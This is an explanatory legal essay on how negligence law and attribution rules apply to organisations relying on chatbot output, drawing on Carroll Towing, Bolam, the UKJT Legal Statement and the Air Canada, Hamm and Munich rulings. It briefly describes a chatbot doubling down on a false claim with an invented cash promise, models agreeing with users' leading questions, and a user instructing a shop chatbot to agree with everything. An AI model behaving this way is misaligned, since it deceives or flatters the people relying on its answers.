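# The legal standard of care for organisations that rely on AI output

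## Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. Its basic rule is that a person who carelessly harms someone else must pay for the harm. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires of someone in the defendant's position, and lawyers call a failure to meet it a breach.

Businesses, hospitals, law firms and public bodies now rely on artificial intelligence for research, calculations, correspondence and answers to customers, and some of the output is wrong. When an organisation acts on a wrong output and someone is harmed as a result, a court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether the organisation took reasonable care in relying on the system. The court does not consider whether the system itself was careful, because an AI system is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Elizabeth Och, in *Negligence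 & AI* (2026), a litigator's survey of the American position, describes the cases as being about human judgment, specifically how people designed, selected, deployed and monitored a system, or failed to do so.

An organisation that uses an AI system in its own business is a deployer, and the company that built the system is its developer. The developer has to take care in building and testing the system, while the deployer has to take care in choosing it, setting it up and relying on its output.

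In the United States, negligence is mainly state law, and Och points out that there is no single federal standard of care for AI. England and Wales form one jurisdiction, where judges have developed negligence law case by case. The two systems have a common origin and share most of their vocabulary, but a decision in one does not bind the courts of the other.

### The four elements

Suppose a warehouse company buys some second-hand steel racking. The manager asks an AI chatbot how much weight each shelf of that model can carry, and the chatbot answers 2,000 kilograms. The manufacturer's manual, which anyone can download, gives the limit as 1,200. Staff load the shelves to 1,900, the racking collapses, and a falling pallet breaks a visiting delivery driver's leg. The driver sues the company for negligence and has to prove four things.

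The company must first have owed the driver a duty to take care. This is easy to establish here, because a business that lets people onto its premises owes them reasonable care for their physical safety. It would be harder if the driver had only lost money. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and they usually look for a special relationship, such as one in which the defendant took responsibility for the accuracy of what it told the claimant.

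The driver must then prove breach by showing that a reasonable warehouse company would have checked the manual before loading the shelves. Showing that the chatbot's answer was false is not enough. A company that checked the figure against the manual and found the same mistake printed there would still have taken reasonable care.

Causation requires that the breach made a difference. If a rusted bolt would have brought the racking down at 1,000 kilograms, the failure to read the manual did not cause the collapse. Causation is harder to prove when nobody can reconstruct why a model produced its answer. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, as the collapse of an overloaded shelf plainly is.

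Finally, the claimant must have suffered loss. If the racking had fallen onto an empty floor, the driver would have no claim, however reckless the loading. Some English summaries, such as Tom Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, combine the last two elements into foreseeable harm caused by the failure, but the requirements are the same.

Most negligence arguments about AI output concern breach of duty, which depends on what a reasonable organisation should know about the output it relies on.

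### Hallucinations

The manager's wrong figure is an example of a hallucination, which is false content that a language model presents as fact. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the business press, gives a made-up citation and a wrong number as typical cases. Shimeng Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026) explains that hallucinations are hard to eliminate because developers build language models to predict probable words, not to verify facts. A model asked about a shelf's capacity generates the kind of answer that tends to follow such a question in the text it learned from. The answer will probably be right if the true figure was common in that text. If it was rare or absent, the model may well generate a figure anyway, with the right units and a plausible size.

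Fluent output hides errors because people judge each other's work partly by its surface. A junior employee who does not know the capacity of a shelf hesitates, writes "about 2,000?" in the margin, or leaves the box empty, which shows a supervisor where to look. A language model's invented answer may show no such sign of doubt. The model can cite a court case that never happened, complete with two parties, a year, a volume and a page number, because the form of a citation is far easier to learn than the contents of the law reports. Rereading the answer more carefully does not help much, since the error is not visible in it. It is more useful to verify the answer, which means checking it against an independent source, such as the manual, law report or bank statement, before anyone acts on it.

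Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer is a poor way to check that answer. Cai recounts a Chinese case in which a student corrected a chatbot's inaccurate information about a university campus. The chatbot repeated the claim and generated a promise to pay the student RMB100,000 if it proved wrong.

Hallucination is also relevant to foreseeability. Och lists it, with bias and overreliance, among the widely recognised categories of AI risk that a claimant can point to. She says the court's central question is often whether a reasonable organisation should have anticipated the category of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. The warehouse company could not have known that the chatbot would be wrong about this shelf, but in 2026 it could hardly claim not to know that chatbots get numbers wrong.

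### The reasonable person

Courts measure breach against the conduct of a reasonable person, whom English judges traditionally called the man on the Clapham omnibus. The test is objective, so a manager's honest belief in a chatbot's output is no defence if a reasonable manager would have doubted it. Inexperience is also a weak defence. English law holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, and there is no obvious reason to treat a company in its first month with a new AI tool more leniently.

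The standard of the reasonable person does not require perfection or hindsight, so a court has to ask what was reasonable when the defendant acted. This could matter a good deal with AI, because a court may rule years later, when both the technology and the way people use it have changed. Och expects defendants to argue that no settled practice existed at the time and that claimants are judging them by later expectations.

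Without further criteria, the "reasonable person" is little more than a label for the court's conclusion. Judges have made the standard somewhat more specific by weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk, looking at what others in the trade do, and, for professionals, asking what competent members of the profession would accept.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known statement of the weighing exercise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. Two men working from a tug carelessly readjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted off and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could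 have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee (the attendant supplied by its owner) had gone ashore the evening before and had not come back.

The tug interests were plainly at fault for the lines. The question that produced the formula was whether the barge's owner had also been careless, in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand went through thirteen earlier decisions on absent attendants and found no general rule in them. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

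B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its likelihood. The comparison assumes that the precaution would have removed the risk. Where it would only have reduced the risk, the fair comparison is between its cost and the part of the expected loss that it would have prevented.

Hand suggested only that the algebra might "bring this notion into relief", and he put no numbers into it. He used it to show how the answer depends on the circumstances. A storm raises P, and so does a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly shifting barges. But an attendant cannot live aboard without a break, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in that harbour, in the rush of wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The bargee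 had been away for twenty-one hours and had made up a story to explain it. The owner therefore recovered all of the damages for the collision but only two thirds of those for the sinking.

The most famous formula in American negligence law comes from an admiralty case with a deliberately narrow holding, where the court used it to reduce the claimant's own damages. It does not bind state courts, which hear most negligence claims. It is influential because it describes what judges and juries were already doing, and English courts weigh the same considerations without using the formula. For the warehouse, the burden (B) is a few minutes with a manual and the loss (L) is a crushed leg or worse, so even a small chance of a wrong answer justifies the check. Spending the same few minutes checking an AI-written caption for the staff newsletter would prevent almost no harm.

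### Custom and its limits

The warehouse company might answer that everyone in its trade now asks a chatbot for load ratings instead of looking them up. Custom, what others in the same trade usually do, is evidence of reasonable care. It suggests that a precaution is practicable, or that people who know the work think it unnecessary. But custom does not settle whether the company took reasonable care, and the leading American authority for this is an earlier opinion by the same judge.

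The Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) arose from the loss of two coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast in March 1928. Two tugs were towing them from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, and neither tug had a radio receiver adequate for picking up weather warnings. The trial judge found that with adequate receivers the crews could have heard the warnings in time and should then have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, which they had passed in fair weather. He held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked adequate radios, and the barges unseaworthy for other reasons, including failed pumps.

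Few other tug owners carried radios either. In the passage that Whitney reproduces for an economics course, Hand accepted that reasonable care is in most cases common care. But he would not let an industry set its own standard, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so necessary that even universal neglect does not excuse their omission. Hand noted that an adequate radio was cheap, reasonably reliable, and a great protection to the vessels in tow. He was weighing the same considerations that he expressed as algebra fifteen years later in *Carroll Towing*.

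The case is a slightly weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Hand said there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", because some lines had them and some did not, so he was not overriding a settled practice. In *Carroll Towing*, he said that if barges in the harbour customarily went unattended at night, that might be a matter "where custom should control". Custom seems to count for most where cost and risk are closely balanced, and for little where the precaution is cheap and the danger serious, as with the manual.

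Practice around AI is new and uneven, so courts have less custom to rely on than in most trades. Och expects American courts to piece together a benchmark from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony, and after-the-event assessments of what precautions were available.

### The professional test

Suppose the warehouse company had hired a structural engineer, who took the figure from the chatbot. The ordinary reasonable person knows nothing about steel, so English law applies a different standard to people who profess a skill. The modern test comes from Mr Justice McNair's direction to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), where a patient sued over fractures he suffered during electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to give relaxant drugs before the treatment. The judge told the jury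 that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do it differently. The jury found for the hospital. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, traces the test to a line of cases going back more than a hundred years and records considerable criticism of it.

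The obvious criticism is that it lets a profession set its own standard, which Hand had refused to let the tug owners do. The House of Lords partly answered this criticism in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered catastrophic brain damage after respiratory failure in hospital. The doctor had failed to attend him, and the central question became whether it would have been negligent for her to attend and not insert a breathing tube. Expert witnesses disagreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept a practice merely because experts support it. Their opinion must have a logical basis, meaning that they have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He accepted that in some cases a judge will not be satisfied that the body of opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (the passage is set out in *Bolitho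 v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a case note from isurv, a reference service for surveyors). He expected such cases to be rare, and the boy's family lost.

To rely on *Bolam*, the engineer has to find a responsible body of engineers who would use an unchecked chatbot figure for a load-bearing structure. Even if such a body existed, it would need a logical reason for not checking the figure against a free manual, and it is hard to see what that reason would be. A more realistic dispute would involve a task where checking is expensive and competent engineers disagree about how much to do. In that case, *Bolam* could protect a defendant who checked less than others.

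The standard is less clear when software does most of the professional's task. William Flenley, in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence* (2026), asks whether legal work produced by an AI system should be held to the standard of the reasonably competent human solicitor, or to a different one because no human produced it. The fullest treatment of this question in English law so far keeps the human standard and applies it to the professional's decision to use the tool.

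### The UKJT Legal Statement

That treatment is the Legal Statement on liability for AI harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The UKJT is an industry-led, government-sponsored group that exists to promote the use of English law for new technology. It is chaired by the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge of England and Wales. The official page, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, lists six drafters, led by Matthew Lavy KC, and an expert group of eight that includes academics and practising lawyers. Work began in December 2024, and the UKJT consulted on a draft in January and February 2026. The final text runs to about 130 pages and covers unintended harm.

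The Taskforce's statement has the weight of a careful opinion from well-placed authors, but it is not law. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the Taskforce disclaims any intention to give legal advice and tells readers not to rely on the text for the facts of a particular case. English judges have, however, adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to *AI liability clarified?*, a report in the legal technology press. Lavy told the Law Gazette, the journal for solicitors in England and Wales, that the drafters set out the law as it stands and deliberately gave no view on what it should be.

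The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), they use "autonomous" to capture three features: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user's limited ability to control the output. The definition is broad, but it excludes software whose every response a programmer has fixed in advance. These features also make care difficult. A tool that answered ninety-nine load questions correctly may get the hundredth wrong. The manager cannot find the error by following the working, as he could with a colleague's arithmetic, and an instruction to give only accurate figures does not guarantee accurate figures. A deployer's care therefore has to go mostly into choosing the model, testing it, deciding which tasks to give it, and checking its output.

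The drafters conclude that existing negligence principles can deal with AI. According to Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. Professionals owe reasonable skill and care when they use AI, as in the rest of their work. The practice of competent colleagues sets the standard, and expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies inform it. A professional may fall short by using AI for the wrong task, choosing an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence, or failing to test the tool or validate its output, and possibly by not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

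### Few judgments, and several neighbouring kinds of rule

All this is prediction, because there are almost no judgments in England, and very few elsewhere, in which a court has measured an organisation's reliance on AI output against the negligence standard. The drafters, quoted in the Law Gazette, see no conceptual reason why negligence should not cover harm from AI, but they add that it "does not appear to have been so applied to date".

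The closest decisions concern AI developers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia trial court ruled in May 2025 on a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. Fault was one of the issues, and Eric Goldman explains the court's reasoning in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", since that would impose liability without fault. Walters needed evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, and he had none. The Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly in the case of the student and the campus chatbot. Cai reports that it applied a fault-based test and found no fault in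 the provider, which had given warnings and built in safeguards against hallucination.

Neither claimant had suffered any real loss either, so these were weak cases that a defendant could have won on several grounds. Goldman also sees a problem with the Georgia court's reliance on industry standards, because a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the standards it then meets. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, an American court can still find a company that met industry standards negligent if somebody brings evidence of a better precaution.

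Neither ruling helps a deployer much. The Georgia court reasoned that a user who had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings would not have believed the output without trying to verify it, and the journalist who received the false statement confirmed within about ninety minutes that it was wrong. Such warnings help the developer's defence, but they also make a business customer look more careless if it relies on the output without verifying it.

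Because there is so little direct authority, lawyers turn to related material. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, for instance, reads the Statement alongside recently reported cases and guidance from the regulators of surveyors, financial firms, barristers and solicitors. These sources are useful evidence of what care requires, but they are not findings of negligence, and their thresholds differ from the one for negligence.

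A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in its own proceedings. Unlike a negligence claim, it does not require proof of loss, so a judge can penalise a lawyer for filing an invented case even if the other side noticed it the same day and nobody lost money. American court rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into law and fact before signing a filing. Decisions under those rules are good evidence of how judges regard unchecked citations, but weaker evidence of how thoroughly a warehouse, for example, should check a load rating.

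When a chatbot makes a false statement, courts often first consider whether it counts as the company's own statement (attribution). If it does, the company may be liable without any finding that it was careless, depending on the country and the claim. For example, the statement may have become a term of a contract. Only some of these claims are for negligent misrepresentation, where the claimant must show that the statement was false and made without reasonable care, and that they suffered loss by reasonably relying on it.

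Professional bodies can discipline a member whose client came to no harm, and they sometimes write guidance to raise practice above the legal minimum. An English court will treat that guidance as evidence of what competent members of the profession do. After *Bolitho*, it may still find that the practice was not good enough. It may also find that a professional who departed from the guidance took reasonable care.

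## When a chatbot's statement counts as the organisation's own

A customer misled by a chatbot must first show that the chatbot's statement counts as the company's own. This is rarely difficult when a human employee made the statement, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work. Vicarious liability does not apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot itself commit a wrong.

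Air Canada, a German cosmetic clinic and Google each denied responsibility for false statements their systems produced, and all three lost. Only Air Canada's customer had to prove carelessness, because the other two claims rested on German rules about unfair competition and damaging publications. Under those rules, a court can order a company to stop even if it has been careful.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

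The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for passengers travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

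Air Canada's chatbot was wrong to say that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the airline's site, which ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for a partial refund on 17 November, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but they could not agree on a refund.

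Moffatt had no lawyer and did not specify a legal basis for the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Under Canadian law, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss.

Rivers found a duty of care in the commercial relationship between the airline and its passenger. Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the submission remarkable. The famous phrase is his paraphrase of the airline's argument. He rejected the argument in a few lines, reasoning that a chatbot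 is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. For the same reason, he found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable.

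The tribunal member dealt with carelessness in one sentence, finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The airline had given him no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision does not mention any testing or monitoring. *Moffatt* is therefore a poor guide to how much care a deployer has to take. A company that produced its test records might have won on this element, but the decision does not indicate what those records would have needed to show.

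The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference between the full and reduced fares, with the taxes adjusted, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little. The damages put Moffatt in the same position as if the chatbot's answer had been true, which is not the usual measure in tort. The result is still defensible, because if the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt would presumably have applied before flying and paid the same reduced fare.

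Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff, but it never produced the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved any contractual defence. A company that produced the relevant terms could have a stronger argument.

The decision has very little weight as a precedent. It does not bind any court, and Rivers decided it on written submissions, with no lawyer for the passenger and an employee representing the airline. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, from the Canadian Bar Association, remarked that the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small claims court. According to Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the decision is an incremental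 step from earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. That is a fair description of the attribution point, which seems right and which later courts have reached through longer reasoning.

### The clinic chatbot in Hamm

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, gave the fullest reasoning so far on 12 May 2026 (case I-4 UKl 3/25). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment on its website, sued Aesthetify GmbH, a company that offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", and neither has qualified as a specialist in plastic surgery.

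On 3 April 2025 a user asked the chatbot on the company's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered that they were. In reply to two more questions, it described them as specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment. The company had never made any such claim on its own web pages.

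The association sued under the German Act against Unfair Competition, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. These include false statements about a trader's qualifications that could lead consumers to make decisions they otherwise would not. The association had to show that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct. It did not have to prove that the company had been careless, that any patient had believed the chatbot, or that anyone had lost money.

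Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's statements were not its own, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human decided on any particular answer. The judges in Hamm accepted that nobody at the company had decided what the chatbot would say. They relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. That software also produced each document without human involvement, and the court treated the result as the operator's own act. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software used passages written by people, which the chatbot perhaps did not, but they thought this difference did not matter.

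The court gave more weight to the company's control over the chatbot. Aesthetify had switched it off as soon as the association complained. It then had the model instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and had a filter added to remove the word from its answers. The court inferred that the company had enough influence over the chatbot all along, and that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communicating with patients. The company said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate texts from the company's website, but this made no difference because the Act makes a business responsible for its contractors.

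Using a company's prompt repair as evidence against it may seem unfair, and American federal courts restrict the practice. They do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, but they may admit them as proof of control if the defendant disputes having control. The Hamm court used the repair to show control, and later also to show how easy the precaution would have been.

Aesthetify's other main argument was that it had owed, at most, a duty to take reasonable precautions, and that it could not have foreseen these answers. The court held that this duty was irrelevant. It applies to a business that creates a serious risk of third parties breaking the rules, such as the operator of an online marketplace where other people sell. A chatbot is not a third party, so Aesthetify had broken the rules itself.

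The judges added that the company would have lost even if the duty had applied. Cosmetic patients obviously want to know whether their doctor is a specialist, partly because the press has covered botched procedures for years, and the company itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. Standards are also stricter in health care. A careful operator would therefore have expected the question and seen that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. Since the fix was easy, the company should have made it before launch. This passage was not necessary for the result, but it is more useful than *Moffatt* for understanding what care involves. The judges weighed much the same factors as Learned Hand did in *Carroll Towing*.

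The court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the three descriptions or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It also ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter, and gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the ruling was not final as of June 2026.

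DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets this ruling and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The two rulings agree on attribution, but a consumer association in Canada could not use *Moffatt* to obtain an order like the one in Hamm, and a disappointed patient in Germany could not use the Hamm ruling to recover money without proving a good deal more. The Hamm reasoning may be easier to apply elsewhere in the EU, because the court found its reading consistent with the definition of a commercial practice in the relevant EU directive.

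### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Sixteen days later, the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Google (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). This time the complaint came from a publishing house and one of its companies rather than from customers. They objected to statements about them that Google's search engine was showing to other people.

In January 2026, a search for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes and Google displays on its results page. Google's autocomplete had suggested that combination of search terms. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher to subscription traps and to companies with which it had no connection, described the features of the supposed scam, and advised readers what to do about it. The first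 source it cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else, which did not mention the publisher.

The publisher relied on the German Civil Code and a company's right to its reputation. Under the Code, a person who unlawfully interferes with such a right must stop, even if they are not at fault. Google argued that it was at most an indirect contributor, like any search engine that displays other people's pages. The Federal Court of Justice had held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because nobody can vet the whole internet in advance.

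The Munich court held that an AI Overview, unlike a list of search results, is Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording and structure, and it answered the user's question instead of listing places to look. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone. The judges also noted that accepting Google's argument would have left the publisher with no remedy against anyone where a falsehood was not obvious, because it could not sue the owners of the linked pages for claims they had never made. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

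Google replied that the links let readers check the overview, and that people know not to trust AI output blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

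Freedom of expression gave Google little protection. The court classified some of the claims as opinions, which German law normally protects strongly, but it gave them less weight because an algorithm had generated them and they did not express a person's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for them as its own statements, without the protection a human author would have had.

The ruling is an interim injunction from a first-instance court, which decided on provisional evidence, including a sworn statement that the publisher had no link with the other companies. A full trial could turn out differently. The court refused to prohibit two of the claims: one did not appear in the overviews, and the publisher had not shown that the other, about a debt collector, was false. The court also left open whether Google might have a duty to check only after a complaint. That question did not affect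 the outcome, because the publisher had complained on 2 February and a similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Google had to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. A Google spokesperson quoted by the German broadcaster DW said that the company invests heavily in the quality of the overviews.

Google had also built the AI, put it on its own search page and controlled the algorithms, and the court relied on that control. A shop that rents a chatbot from a developer controls much less. The Hamm ruling is the closer authority for such a shop, because control over the instructions and the filter was enough in that case.

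Neither German court awarded damages. An order to stop applies to future conduct and places relatively little burden on a careful company, which is a reason not to require fault. German law generally does require intention or negligence before a company must pay compensation under either set of rules. A deployer can therefore lose a case like the one in Hamm without having been careless, but a customer's claim for compensation will usually depend on whether the deployer met the standard of care.

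### The test in England and Wales

Enyo Law notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The best available guide is the UKJT Legal Statement. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the drafters' view that liability for negligent misstatement requires a company or individual to have made the false statement, had it made on their behalf, or adopted it.

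A chatbot speaks on a company's behalf if the company holds it out as doing so. A business that puts a chatbot on its website normally implies that it has authorised the information there, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. An English court would very likely also have found that the chatbot in *Moffatt* spoke for Air Canada. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the speaker, because customers think they are dealing with the airline, not the company that trained its chatbot.

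A company can adopt a statement that it did not originate. If an insurance clerk asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a policy covers flood damage and pastes the answer into an email to the policyholder, the insurer has made that statement, whatever tool the clerk used. A public library that lets visitors use the same chatbot, under the developer's name, has probably not adopted the chatbot's statements. According to Slaughter and May, the general rule is that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

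Attributing a chatbot's statement to the organisation does not establish negligence. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) points out that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, but nobody at the company intended or even knew of the sentence that misled the customer. The paper proposes looking for carelessness in the human decisions that allowed the output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. Deceit is harder to prove because somebody must have intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth.

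English law also has a statutory claim that is easier for the customer. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if a false statement of fact led someone into a contract with the company that made it, the company has to prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it. A company may struggle to prove that it believed a chatbot's statement that none of its staff had ever read. An English airline in Air Canada's position could not stay silent about how its chatbot worked and wait for the passenger to prove carelessness.

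### Disclaimers

Many chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. In English law, such a notice can affect whether the company made the statement, whether it accepted responsibility for the statement's accuracy, and whether the customer was entitled to rely on it. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT drafters think a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly presents the output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. The provider may still be making an implied statement about how it developed or tested the tool.

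In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the leading English case on careless statements, an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances and lost money after receiving a favourable reply. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care in giving such a reference, but the agency lost because the bank had headed its letter "without responsibility". Parliament has since limited such disclaimers. A notice that excludes liability for negligence must be reasonable if used between businesses and fair if aimed at consumers.

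A general warning in small print at the foot of a chat window will probably do little to protect a company that has replaced its telephone staff with the chatbot. Both German courts objected that a company that offers a tool as a source of answers is poorly placed to argue that nobody should have believed those answers. The Hamm judges said that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its patients distrusted chatbots. The judges thought that consumers often trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they regard machines as less prone to error.

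A specific warning has a better chance of protecting the company. If Air Canada's chatbot had ended its answer with "check the refund rules on this page before you book", Moffatt would have found it much harder to explain why the link went unread. No court has yet ruled on such a warning. The Munich court stressed that the overview contained no hint of unreliability, so a company that does include one may be able to argue for a different result. But a company that warns its customers about hallucinations cannot later say it did not foresee them, and a judge may ask why it warned about an error it could have fixed.

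### Tricked chatbots, mistaken offers and strangers

Some users try to make a chatbot say something foolish. A user might tell a shop's chatbot to agree with everything, ask whether all televisions are free today, and then demand one. A claim for negligent misrepresentation fails here, even if the statement counts as the shop's, because the user knew their own instruction had produced the answer and did not rely on its truth. More generally, Enyo Law reports the UKJT drafters' view that a deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the system was obviously dangerous or the deployer should have prevented the misuse.

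An honest customer may ask a leading question, such as "I can claim the discount afterwards, can't I?" Language models tend to agree with their users, so a chatbot may wrongly say yes. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false statements prompted by slanted questions, because the questions in that case were neutral. In a negligence claim, the phrasing should not help the company much. Customers have always asked leading questions, so testing a chatbot only with neutral ones does not show how it will respond to the people who use it.

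Offers raise another difficulty, because a promise to buy or sell is not a statement of fact. The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot* describes a Toronto dealership whose chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, enough to clear what he still owed on it. He asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable". Moments later a sales consultant rang to withdraw the offer, saying that an AI chatbot had made it in error. The dealership eventually honoured the deal, so no court had to decide whether it was binding under contract law. Whittaker notes that the UKJT Statement excludes contracts formed by AI.

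The story shows why "absurd" is a less useful label than it sounds. An offer to sell a new car for one dollar is so plainly a mistake that no customer can reasonably rely on it. Quinn's figure was also a mistake, but it matched the outstanding loan to the cent and looked like a figure a dealer might have calculated. A company faces more legal risk when its chatbot's errors are plausible, as hallucinations usually are.

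A statement can also reach someone who has no dealings with the company. Suppose an investor asks a supermarket's customer-service chatbot how many branches will close next year, and sells shares because of a false answer. The supermarket may well have made the statement, since the chatbot spoke for it. But it set up the chatbot to help shoppers, and the investor is a stranger with a purely financial loss. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, on the January draft, expected such claims to depend on whether the company had assumed responsibility for the information and whether relying on it was reasonable in the context. The investor would probably fail on both. Many American states similarly limit the claim to people the defendant meant to guide.

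If the false statement is about the stranger, as it was in Munich, the claim in England would usually be for defamation, and the claimant would not need to prove reliance. Whittaker reports that businesses which use AI to publish content will most likely be liable as commercial publishers, and that several common defences will not be available for statements that no human reviewed. Human review does not remove the risk, because according to Enyo Law anyone who manually reviews the output before publication will be liable as an editor. The claimant must also show serious harm to their reputation, which could be harder to prove if a clear warning says that the text is AI-generated and may contain hallucinations. Giving weight to such a warning is closer to the reasoning in *Walters v. OpenAI* than to the Munich court's.

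### When a customer may rely on the answer

The more widely people know that chatbots make mistakes, the more often companies will argue that a customer's reliance on the answer was unreasonable.

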